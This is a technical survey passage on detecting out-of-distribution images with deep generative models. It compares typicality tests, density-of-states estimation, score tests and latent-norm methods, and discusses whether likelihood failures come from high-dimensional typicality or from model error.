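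The average over all 20 pairings rises from 0.73 for single images to 0.85 for batches of five. With a diffusion model, it rises from 0.70 to 0.81. Computing the diffusion model's full likelihood bound took about a minute per image, so the paper uses only the term for the last step of noise removal. The diffusion results therefore do not test the model's complete likelihood.

Three pairings stay below 0.5 for both kinds of model even with batches of five: CelebA under a CIFAR-10 model, and CelebA and CIFAR-10 under an ImageNet model. The paper questions whether a detector should be expected to separate CIFAR-10 from ImageNet, since both contain photographs of varied everyday objects. That reasoning doesn't apply to CelebA, whose close-up portraits are easy to distinguish from the images in both.

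In 2019, the Glow model trained on CelebA could not distinguish CIFAR-10 from faces, but that failure looks less general in these results. The newer Glow model has an AUROC of 0.77 for single images, and Bomatter and colleagues obtained 0.69 with flow matching. The difference may come from the model or from how each group shrank the CelebA photographs. Bergamin and colleagues found that the shrinking method had a large effect in their experiments.

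For single images, the flow-matching results otherwise resemble those for Glow:

| Trained on | OOD images | Plain likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Typicality improves detection when the OOD images have much higher likelihoods than the training data and slightly worsens it when they have lower ones. It does worse than guessing on CelebA with the model trained on CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues point out that the CelebA likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10 and are more concentrated. If both sets of log-likelihoods were Gaussian with the same mean, an AUROC of 0.42 would imply that the standard deviation for CelebA is about 78% of that for CIFAR-10.

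The choice of model also affects results within newer families, such as diffusion models. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) introduces two diffusion models that represent an image at several levels of detail. Trained on CIFAR-10, they reach single-image typicality AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.74 against SVHN, compared with 0.53 for an earlier diffusion model. The better one needs 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, far fewer than the Glow models of Bergamin and colleagues, but those older models detected SVHN better. With both new models, typicality also perfectly detects random noise and images of a single colour, which a one-sided likelihood rule can't do.

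### Corrupted images

A deployed system may encounter corrupted versions of familiar images more often than images from another dataset. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images altered by 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Using flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for plain likelihood on this dataset.

The results behind this average vary widely by corruption. Changing the contrast tends to raise the likelihood, and the AUROC for this corruption rose from 0.19 with plain likelihood to 0.69 with typicality. Both methods detected added noise almost perfectly. But typicality did worse than chance on JPEG compression (0.44), elastic distortion (0.46) and fog (0.48), and worse than plain likelihood on frost (0.71 versus 0.81).

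*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports the opposite ranking for the same set of corruptions. With a flow called CovariateFlow, plain likelihood scored 0.58 and typicality 0.46. A typicality threshold that catches 95% of the corrupted images also flags 84% of the clean ones. The plain likelihood scores are similar in the two studies, so the results differ mainly on typicality, possibly because the studies used different models.

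Bomatter and colleagues also mixed CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images and looked at which ones their CIFAR-10 model ranked as least typical. Most of the 150 least typical images were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with simple content, such as an object on a plain background. CIFAR-10 likelihoods varied so widely that they included both the highest and lowest values in the mixture. Although the typicality AUROC on this pair was 0.79, a person reviewing only the most suspicious images would have seen mostly false alarms.

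## Does the test work because of typicality or because models are wrong?

A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and a typicality test can use the difference to detect them. Researchers disagree about whether those likelihoods are correct. House numbers may have a high density under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10 but lie outside its typical set. Alternatively, their true density may be close to zero, and the model overestimates it.

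### The typical set hypothesis

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang and colleagues call the first explanation the typical set hypothesis. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Nearly all samples from a high-dimensional distribution fall in its typical set, which can exclude the points of highest density.
2. Deep generative models of images behave this way.
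3. So does the true distribution of the images. House numbers have a high density under it, but they take up so little volume that they practically never occur.
4. A detector should therefore check whether an input is in the typical set, not whether its density is high.

The first step is true of Gaussians and some other families of distributions. Nalisnick and colleagues provide the evidence for the second. Their evidence includes the missing house numbers described earlier. They also never saw their FashionMNIST model generate an all-black image, although it gave that image the highest density of any input they tried.

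These observations don't support the third step, because they are only about models. A model that wrongly gave a high density to a tiny region would also never generate anything from it. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the model's typical set and did not discuss estimation error. Later papers applied the idea to the data distribution.

The best defence of typicality comes from Wang and colleagues, who showed that the failure doesn't require a neural network. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian to each of three image datasets and used SVHN as the OOD data. The likelihood threshold had an AUROC of 0.02 when the Gaussian was trained on CIFAR-10, 0.03 on CelebA and 0.00 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A two-sided test based on distance from the median likelihood reached 0.76, 0.80 and 0.81 respectively.

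A Gaussian's log-density depends only on the distance from the mean, measured relative to the covariance. House numbers therefore lie closer to the mean than photographs do, like the uniform grey image in the earlier example. Wang and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional probability may explain the failures better than a defect in deep models does. But a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so we would also expect this result if wrong models caused the failures.

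### The case for model error

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that it can produce. If house numbers have a high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, they must be in its support. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible, since they wouldn't expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with infinitely many samples. They acknowledge that nobody can test this. If they are right, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a likelihood threshold on a perfect model would separate them from CIFAR-10 images without error.

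They use arithmetic to show how a nearly perfect model could still fail. Suppose there are $10^6$ possible in-distribution inputs, all equally probable, and $10^4$ OOD inputs that the true distribution never produces. A perfect model gives each in-distribution input a probability of $10^{-6}$, which is a negative log-likelihood of 13.8155 nats. Now suppose the model moves 1% of the total probability to the OOD inputs, divided equally among them. Each OOD input gets $0.01/10^4 = 10^{-6}$ and each in-distribution input keeps $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, so every OOD input is now more probable than every in-distribution one.

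The share that has to move must exceed $10^4/(10^6+10^4)$, or about 0.99%. It shrinks along with the number of OOD inputs:

| OOD inputs | Probability moved | In-distribution inputs, nats | OOD inputs, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 13.8255 | 13.8155 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13.8165 | 13.8155 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 13.8156 | 13.8155 |

In the last row, the model's held-out likelihood is almost perfect and only one sample in 10,000 is OOD, but likelihood still ranks every OOD input above every in-distribution input.

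The Glow results described earlier suggest that the share is far smaller for real images. An average house number takes about 6,319 bits under the model trained on SVHN and about 7,339 bits under the model trained on CIFAR-10. If every house number took exactly this many bits, there could be at most $2^{6319}$ of them, because the SVHN model's probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The CIFAR-10 model would then give all of them together a probability of at most $2^{6319-7339} = 2^{-1020}$.

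A model with so little probability on house numbers would never generate one in practice. Removing that probability would improve the model's likelihood on photographs by too little to measure. We therefore can't tell from the model's samples or its held-out likelihood whether the high density is an error.

On this view, the typicality test works because it corrects for a known fault in the model. The model gives some OOD images inflated likelihoods, which are far from the training average, and the test measures that distance. This explanation doesn't rely on typical sets. It fits the 2019 experiments, in which a t-test on the average likelihoods did almost as well as the typicality test.

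### What overlapping supports would imply

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set hypothesis has awkward consequences. If the supports of the in-distribution and OOD data overlap, no detector can perfectly separate individual inputs, even if it knows the true distribution.

This is true, but the unavoidable error can be negligible. In the earlier example of cancelling terms, the supports of the two Gaussians, with means of 0 and 0.6, overlap completely. But a rule that flags an input when its coordinates average more than 1/3 misclassifies fewer than one in $10^{75}$ inputs from either Gaussian. Overlap therefore doesn't prevent a detector from separating CIFAR-10 and SVHN almost perfectly.

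A wrong model can also detect OOD inputs better than a perfect one. If $p$ is the true density and $q$ the density of the OOD data, the best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. A model whose density is proportional to this ratio would therefore do at least as well as one that matches $p$ exactly.

Zhang and colleagues used Glow to show that a worse model can detect OOD inputs slightly better than the true distribution can. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and used its samples as the in-distribution data. They then trained a second Glow model on 40,000 of these samples for only 50 epochs. The second model fit new samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true distribution. But with CelebA as the OOD data, its likelihoods gave an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true likelihoods. The second model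 assigned lower likelihoods than the true distribution to both the samples and the CelebA images, and the drop was larger for the CelebA images.

The difference of 0.02 is small, and the result is less surprising than it sounds. The density $p$ contains no information about which OOD inputs will turn up, so a model's errors can happen to make those inputs easier to detect. This is a reason to doubt that density measures how strange an input is, but it doesn't show that the supports of real datasets are disjoint.

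### Why prefer the typical set?

Even if house numbers do have a high true density, the typical set is not the only small set that contains nearly all the probability. Zhang and colleagues show this with the 75% coin. In the typical set for 100 tosses, they replace the sequence of 75 heads followed by 25 tails with the sequence of 100 heads. The new set is the same size and slightly more probable, because 100 heads is the most probable sequence. A detector based on the new set would accept 100 heads and flag the sequence it replaced.

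The typical set's distinguishing property is that its members have roughly equal probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need it.

A defender of the test can argue that flagging 100 heads is practical, because it causes a false alarm only about once in three trillion runs and a two-headed coin is a plausible fault. A blocked camera lens is likewise a plausible source of black images. But this argument relies on a guess about which faults will occur. The in-distribution data alone can't justify it, because a detector could exclude any other very improbable set with equally few false alarms.

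### Changing the coordinates

Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh argue that density would be an unreliable guide even if the model were perfect. In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, they start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a detector's verdict shouldn't depend on how someone chose to write the data down. An invertible change of coordinates preserves all the information in an input, so an anomaly should remain an anomaly. But densities do change. In one dimension, if $u = f(x)$ for an increasing function $f$, then

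$$p_u(f(x)) = \frac{p_x(x)}{f'(x)}.$$

The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Now choose $f$ to be the cumulative distribution function $F$, which gives the probability of drawing a value no greater than $x$. Its derivative is the density itself, so the new density is $p_x(x)/p_x(x) = 1$ everywhere between 0 and 1. The entropy of this uniform distribution is zero, and so is the negative log-density of every point. The typicality statistic is therefore always zero. For a standard Gaussian, whose entropy is 1.419 nats, the change looks like this:

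| $x$ | $-\log p_x(x)$ | Typicality statistic | $u = F(x)$ | $-\log p_u(u)$ | Typicality statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.919 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.419 | 0 | 0.841 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.919 | 7.5 | 0.99997 | 0 | 0 |

The value 4 is clearly atypical in the original coordinates, but in the new ones the test can't flag it or any other value, however large the batch. The same construction works in many dimensions if one transforms each coordinate using its distribution given the earlier ones.

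Le Lan and Dinh go further and prove that changing a single coordinate is enough to give every point almost any chosen density. Mapping the data to a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions some invertible maps leave the overall distribution unchanged but swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier.

Such maps are contrived, but ordinary image processing can also have a large effect. For example, squaring pixel values that run from 0 to 1 is similar to the gamma correction that cameras and screens apply. The derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$, so each pixel value adds $-\log(2x)$ to the log-density. An image of uniform brightness 0.2 therefore gains $3{,}072 \times \log 4 \approx 4{,}259$ nats relative to one of uniform brightness 0.8, which is more than the gap of about 2,290 nats between SVHN and held-out CIFAR-10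 under Glow. Linear changes are harmless, as explained earlier.

There are three main replies to this objection:

- **Support.** No invertible map can move a point into the support from outside it, as Zhang and colleagues note. If the true density of house numbers is zero, it stays zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model would always detect them.
- **Discrete data.** Pixels take whole-number values, so an image has a probability as well as a density, and relabelling the images doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction doesn't apply directly here. But someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same, for instance by choosing the number of brightness levels.
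- **Density ratios.** If a detector divides the density by a second, background density, the factor $f'(x)$ cancels and the coordinates no longer matter. The operator then has to choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

Le Lan and Dinh respond to the argument about support by saying that even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every image a positive density, so the supports overlap. But that density can be very low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and every possible photograph differs from a given house number by at least ten levels per pixel value. The noise then reduces the log-density at that house number by at least $3{,}072 \times 10^2/2 = 153{,}600$ nats. An ordinary CIFAR-10 image has a negative log-likelihood of only about 7,400 nats under Glow. The typical set hypothesis requires house numbers to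 have a higher density than photographs, which noise alone wouldn't produce.

### Density and the probability of being OOD

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the use of density from another direction. An operator wants to know how probable it is that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{in-distribution}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{in-distribution})} \times \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{in-distribution})}.$$

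A generative model estimates only the denominator of the first fraction. A low-density input may be even less probable under any realistic alternative, and a high-density input may be far more probable under some alternative.

Their example uses a standard Gaussian for in-distribution data and a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for OOD data. The model is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean $\mu$. With $\mu = 0$, the model is perfect, and its likelihood has an AUROC of about 0.86. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the model fits the in-distribution data worse and worse, but the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible. The badly fitting model assigns lower likelihoods to larger values, which is the right ranking for this OOD distribution. The perfect model also assigns low likelihoods to large negative values, although the OOD data hardly ever include them.

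Typicality doesn't avoid the problem, because an input can be typical in one respect and atypical in another. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the norm of a sample is close to 55.4, and the average of its coordinates is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.018. The origin has a highly atypical norm of 0, but its average is exactly the expected value. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical norm of exactly $\sqrt{3072}$, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high.

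The formal definition of the typical set does favour the norm, because the log-density of this Gaussian depends only on the norm. Li and colleagues reply that the definition relies on the density, which depends on the coordinates, so someone has to decide which features matter. They give the example of a dataset with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, and so are the breeds within each species, each cat breed is 100 times as probable as each dog breed. An accurate model then makes every dog look more suspicious than every cat, which is useless to someone looking for animals that are neither.

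The typicality test would treat the dogs and cats alike, but unhelpfully. The surprise is 7.6 nats for each dog breed and 3.0 nats for each cat breed. Every animal in the dataset is therefore 2.3 nats from the entropy of 5.3 nats, which the test uses as its most typical value.

### Why models might overrate simple images

If models do give house numbers too high a density, the training objective alone can't explain why. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove that any bounded density can be raised arbitrarily high on a finite set of OOD inputs without changing it on the training data. The training objective is the same for both versions, so the density a model gives OOD inputs depends on its architecture and the training procedure.

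They traced the cause in flows to coupling layers, which shift and rescale half of their input. Each layer uses the other half, the visible pixels, to predict a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$. It adds $t$ to the hidden pixels and multiplies the result by $\exp(s)$. Large values of $s$ increase the volume term of the likelihood, but they also enlarge the codes, which makes the codes less probable unless the shift has already brought the hidden pixels close to zero. The likelihood is therefore high when the layer can predict hidden pixels from visible ones.

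In standard flows, the hidden pixels are next to visible ones. Predicting a pixel from its neighbours works for almost any image with smooth areas, and especially well for plain backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues hid the top or bottom half of the image instead, one layer of the flow encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used that information to reconstruct the top. A flow trained only on clothing could reconstruct handwritten digits this way.

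Kirichenko and colleagues then changed the architecture to make these shortcuts harder. A flow trained on FashionMNIST with a narrow bottleneck in the networks that predict $s$ and $t$ gave MNIST lower likelihoods than clothing, which reversed the usual ranking. A pattern of hidden pixels that forced information to pass through three layers had a similar effect. For flows trained on CelebA, both changes narrowed the gap, but SVHN still had slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

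They also trained flows on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. The likelihood threshold worked almost perfectly when the training data was CelebA or SVHN, and reached an AUROC of 0.73 when the flow was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. The features had 1,792 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for the pixels, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels.

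Other kinds of model may have similar shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet could often accurately restore noisy pictures of textures, although it had never trained on them. When used as an anomaly score, the model's training loss failed badly at detecting these textures.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a model can have high densities in places where it never generates anything. Their account rests on local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data around a point can vary. They illustrate it with a model in three dimensions that mixes two widely separated Gaussians:

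- The in-distribution part is a flat disc, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. It has weight $1-\delta$.
- The OOD part is a thin needle, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. It has a tiny weight $\delta$.

The density at the centre of the needle, divided by that at the centre of the disc, is

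$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the needle's density is ten times as high, but only one sample in a million comes from it. This also explains the asymmetry between paired datasets. A model can give simple images a high density while assigning them almost no total probability, because they vary in few directions. Giving a more complex kind of image a high density would require so much total probability that the model would start generating such images.

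Kamkari and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues' claim that poor fit is to blame. A flow they trained on FashionMNIST assigned clearly lower likelihoods to its own samples than to MNIST digits. The flow is by definition a perfect model of its own samples, so the reversal can occur without any estimation error. This is good evidence that typicality describes the model, but it isn't evidence about the distribution of real clothing photographs. Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the true in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap and that the true density of the OOD data is close to zero. Under these assumptions, the model's high density on OOD data is an error even if the region contains very little probability, so the two groups disagree less than they suggest.

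### What would settle the question

Much of the usual evidence fits both explanations. We would expect models never to generate house numbers, two-sided tests to succeed and flows to assign lower likelihoods to their own samples than to digits, whether or not the true density is high. Experiments that train models to give low likelihoods to a chosen OOD dataset also fit both. Zhang and colleagues found that PixelCNN++ could learn this without losing likelihood on its own data. But if house numbers have a total probability near $2^{-1020}$, this would be possible even if the original density were correct.

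Experiments with a known true distribution are more informative. Wang and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated its distribution as the true one. They created outliers by setting half of each latent code to zero, which should give images of higher density outside the typical set. They then used 80,000 samples from the VAE to train PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, which learns a density without normalising it. Both models generally gave the outliers higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, as the VAE did, but the energy-based model separated the two groups much less clearly than the VAE. Some energy-based models give SVHN lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10, but this experiment is a reason not to assume that those models are the accurate ones.

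In both this experiment and Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Glow, the measured errors lowered the likelihood of OOD images relative to ordinary ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues blame errors that raise it. However, both experiments treated a neural network's distribution as the true one, and those networks gave every image a positive density. A fairer test of the model-error explanation would train models on samples from a synthetic distribution that cannot produce the OOD images, then check whether the models still assign those images too high a likelihood.

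For real photographs, the most useful evidence comes from comparing different models. If house numbers or digits have a high density under the true distribution, accurate models of different kinds should all assign them a high density. Instead, the ranking of MNIST and FashionMNIST depends on the layers inside the flow. In the 2019 experiments, NotMNIST letters had the same likelihoods as clothing under PixelCNN but very different ones under a VAE. At least some of these models must be wrong about OOD images. Average likelihood can't show which ones, because errors in regions with so little probability barely affect it. A defender of typicality therefore can't use the standard flows' better likelihoods on their own data as evidence that they are more accurate on OOD images than flows with altered layers.

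This evidence favours model error, in the sense that architecture largely determines the likelihoods that models assign to OOD images. It doesn't establish that the true density of house-number images is low. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 can't determine the density so far from any of them, and whether it is low also depends on the choice of coordinates.

The two explanations have different implications for better models. If house numbers really are high-density but atypical, the typicality test will still separate them from photographs even with a perfect model. If their high likelihood is an error, the test depends on that error being large. A model that partly corrected it could give house numbers the same likelihoods as photographs, and the test would then miss them. Kirichenko and colleagues' altered CelebA flows come close to this, assigning nearly equal average likelihoods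 to faces and house numbers.

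## Typicality tests that use other statistics

The typicality test reduces each input to its log-likelihood, so it misses any unfamiliar input whose log-likelihood is ordinary. Several later tests also compare an input with what is usual for the training data but measure something other than log-likelihood. Each of these also misses some unfamiliar inputs, as Zhang and colleagues' proof implies, but can detect some that the original test misses.

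### Density of states estimation

A log-likelihood is often a sum of terms, and unusual terms can add up to an ordinary total. Glow, for example, adds the log-density of an image's code to a volume term. If the log-density is 300 nats lower than usual and the volume term is 300 nats higher, the likelihood is ordinary, even though 300 nats is nearly eight standard deviations for the log-density of a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian code.

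Morningstar and colleagues found this pattern in one of the failures from 2019, where the typicality test could not distinguish CIFAR-10 images from CelebA faces using a Glow model trained on the faces. On a plot of one term against the other, the test accepts points in a diagonal band. The CIFAR-10 images lay inside this band but were visibly separate from the faces.

Their method, density of states estimation (DoSE), checks several statistics of each input. The name comes from statistical physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value, such as an energy. The procedure has six steps:

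1. Train a generative model, keeping a random part of the training data aside.
2. Compute the chosen statistics for every training input.
3. Fit a density to the values of each statistic by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at every observed value and averages the bumps.
4. For each input to be judged, look up the density at each of its values and add the logarithms. A low total is suspicious.
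5. Check that the totals for training inputs and held-out inputs have similar distributions.
6. Choose how many held-out inputs to reject, and set the threshold accordingly.

For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two terms. For a VAE, the five statistics include the reconstruction term and the divergence between the encoder's distribution of codes and the prior. These statistics take almost no extra computation because the model already calculates them when computing the likelihood.

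Adding the log-densities in step 4 assumes the statistics are independent, which is false for Glow, where one is the sum of the other two. A second version replaces the densities with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a single boundary around all the statistics. Both versions learn from the model's training inputs, so if the model has memorised those inputs, new in-distribution inputs will look atypical. Morningstar and colleagues saw extreme memorisation in both VAEs and Glow until they changed how they trained the models, for instance by penalising large weights in Glow.

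#### The bound on typicality

Morningstar and colleagues justify the method with a bound. Let $p$ be the true distribution and $q$ any density that a detector uses in its place. For $s$ independent inputs from $p$, let $Y$ be their average negative log-density under $q$ minus the entropy $H(p)$. Then

$$P(|Y| \ge \epsilon) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)^2 + \frac{1}{s}\mathrm{Var}_p[\log q(x)]}{\epsilon^2}.$$

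The bound follows from applying Markov's inequality to $Y^2$. The mean of $Y$ is the divergence and its variance is the second term in the numerator, so the numerator is the expected value of $Y^2$.

Maximum-likelihood training reduces the divergence but not the variance. The variance has little effect on a test of a large batch but its full effect on a test of a single input, so Morningstar and colleagues consider a model's own density a poor choice for judging single inputs.

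However, the bound limits only how often ordinary inputs look atypical and does not cover OOD inputs. The change of coordinates that makes every density equal to 1 brings both terms of the bound to zero, yet the resulting test detects nothing. The bound also gave little practical guidance on which statistic to use. When Morningstar and colleagues estimated it for different statistics, several had indistinguishable values, so they combined the statistics instead of picking one.

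#### Results

The table gives single-image AUROCs, with a VAE in the first row and Glow in the others.

| Trained on | OOD images | Plain likelihood | Typicality | DoSE, separate densities | DoSE, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
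| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |

DoSE improves most on the dataset pairs where likelihood fails, including CelebA against CIFAR-10. It barely helps with CIFAR-100, and none of the methods detects upside-down photographs.

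Some of the CelebA results may be partly due to image processing. Bergamin and colleagues approximately reproduced the plain-likelihood figure of 0.914 only when they shrank the faces by nearest-neighbour interpolation. With bilinear interpolation, Glow's likelihood scored about 0.53. The model trained on CelebA also detected mirrored faces with an AUROC above 0.9, although a mirrored face is as ordinary as the original, so the detector was probably responding to something other than the content of the pictures.

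An operator doesn't have to choose the statistics very carefully. In a simulation on FashionMNIST against MNIST, adding 10,000 statistics of random noise lowered the AUROC by only about 1%. Adding about 80 statistics designed to make every OOD input look perfectly typical lowered it by the same amount. These datasets are easy to tell apart, though, and with a harder pair, fewer unhelpful statistics would presumably have the same effect.

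### The score test and Fisher's method

Bergamin and colleagues wanted statistics that work for any differentiable model, not just flows or VAEs. They took one from classical statistics, Rao's score test of 1948. The score here is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$, so it measures how the model would have to change to fit the new data better. With $\ell(\theta)$ as the log-likelihood of the new inputs and $\theta_0$ as the trained parameters, the statistic is

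$$S = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_0)^{\mathsf T}\, I(\theta_0)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_0).$$

The Fisher information matrix $I$ describes how much the gradient normally varies from one input to the next. After training, the gradients of ordinary inputs average roughly zero, and each has a typical size. An input whose gradient is much larger than usual gets a large $S$.

A network with a million parameters has a Fisher matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, which is far too large to invert. Bergamin and colleagues keep only the diagonal and estimate it by averaging the squared gradients over the training data. The statistic is the sum over parameters of the input's squared gradient divided by that parameter's training average. The operator must compute a separate gradient for every training input during setup, and one more for every input tested. Bergamin and colleagues computed them one at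 a time.

#### Two Gaussian examples

The two tests depend on different properties of a batch, even when the model is perfect. If the in-distribution data follow a standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions and the mean is the model's only parameter, the score statistic for a batch is $\lVert x_1 + \dots + x_n\rVert^2$, up to a constant factor, while the typicality statistic depends only on the individual lengths $\lVert x_i \rVert$.

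The score test can detect OOD inputs that the typicality test misses. Suppose two OOD inputs come from the same Gaussian restricted to positive coordinates. Their lengths have exactly the usual distribution, so the typicality test does no better than guessing. But the two inputs point in similar directions, so their sum is longer than usual. The score statistic is the squared length of this sum, and for $D = 3{,}072$ it averages about 10,055 instead of 6,144, which is 25 standard deviations higher. The example needs at least two inputs, because with one input, both tests depend only on its length.

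**The typicality test succeeds and the score test fails.** The OOD input is the origin, which is also the model's mean. Changing the mean would not increase the input's likelihood, so the score statistic is zero, its lowest possible value. The typicality test easily flags the input because its likelihood is far higher than that of typical samples.

#### Combining the p-values

The two statistics have different scales, so Bergamin and colleagues convert each to a p-value on held-out data and combine them by Fisher's method:

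$$X^2 = -2\,(\ln p_{\text{typ}} + \ln p_{\text{score}}).$$

If the p-values are independent and the input is in-distribution, $X^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom. The combined p-value is then $P(1 - \ln P)$, where $P$ is the product of the two p-values. Two moderately low p-values of 0.03 combine to 0.007. But p-values of 0.01 and 0.9 combine to 0.051, so a high p-value from one test can keep the combined test from flagging an input that the other test would flag at the 1% level.

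Independence seems a fair assumption here. For PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST, the correlation between the statistics was −0.014, and $X^2$ followed the expected curve.

The next table gives single-image AUROCs for typicality, the score test and their combination, in that order.

| Model | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, version 1 | 0.83, 0.88, 0.94 | 0.65, 0.64, 0.68 |
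| PixelCNN++, version 2 | 0.76, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.65, 0.71, 0.73 |
| Glow, RMSProp optimiser | 0.48, 0.91, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.79, 0.87 |
| Glow, Adam optimiser | 0.70, 0.87, 0.88 | 0.86, 0.77, 0.86 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.49, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.86 |

Combining the tests helps most when both are somewhat informative, as with PixelCNN++. When typicality is at chance, as with the RMSProp version of Glow on FashionMNIST, adding it to the score test lowers the result from 0.91 to 0.86. The loss was larger on CelebA faces shrunk by bilinear interpolation, where the same type of Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, scored 0.39 with typicality, 0.66 with the score test and 0.54 with both. On CIFAR-100, the combination stayed below 0.60 for every model. Its main benefit is that it rarely does as badly as the worse of the two tests, which helps an operator who doesn't know which one that will be.

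With pairs of images, combining the typicality test and the score test worked better than either test alone for most models. For the second PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the typicality test scored 0.77, the score test 0.72 and the combination 0.82.

The Fisher matrix matters even in its crude diagonal form. Without it, the statistic reduces to the length of the gradient, which did well on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.86. But for models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, its AUROC ranged from 0.10 to 0.92, while the score test's stayed above 0.95. The score test is also sensitive to when training stops. Its AUROC against SVHN fell from 0.79 to 0.69 between two checkpoints of one Glow model with nearly the same likelihood.

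### Distance from the sphere in a flow's latent space

A flow's codes $z$ for in-distribution images should look like draws from a standard Gaussian, which lie close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. Choi and colleagues therefore proposed in 2018 to flag an image when

$$\big|\,\lVert z\rVert - \sqrt{d}\,\big|$$

is large. This is the annulus method that caught NotMNIST letters but no MNIST digits in the 2019 experiments. It needs only the code, which the flow computes anyway.

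A vector's length doesn't show how that length is spread over its coordinates. Osada and colleagues give the example of $(\sqrt5, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, which has exactly the typical length in five dimensions. With only five coordinates, this vector isn't very strange, since a Gaussian coordinate exceeds $\sqrt5$ in size about 2.5% of the time. In 3,072 dimensions, the same construction gives a vector with one coordinate at 55.4 standard deviations and all the others at zero, and the test still classifies it as typical.

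Osada and colleagues found a real case in images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which changes a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. They split the codes of these images into parts of 2,688 and 384 coordinates. The lengths of both parts were unusual, but the deviations cancelled in the length of the whole code.

#### Reconstruction error

Their fix uses the whole code $f(x)$. A flow is mathematically invertible, so decoding $f(x)$ should return $x$ exactly, but rounding on a computer introduces small errors, which the flow magnifies wherever it stretches space sharply. Osada and colleagues argue that this happens just outside the region where the training data lie, because the density has to drop steeply there. The reconstruction error $\lVert x - f^{-1}(f(x))\rVert$ should therefore be larger for OOD images.

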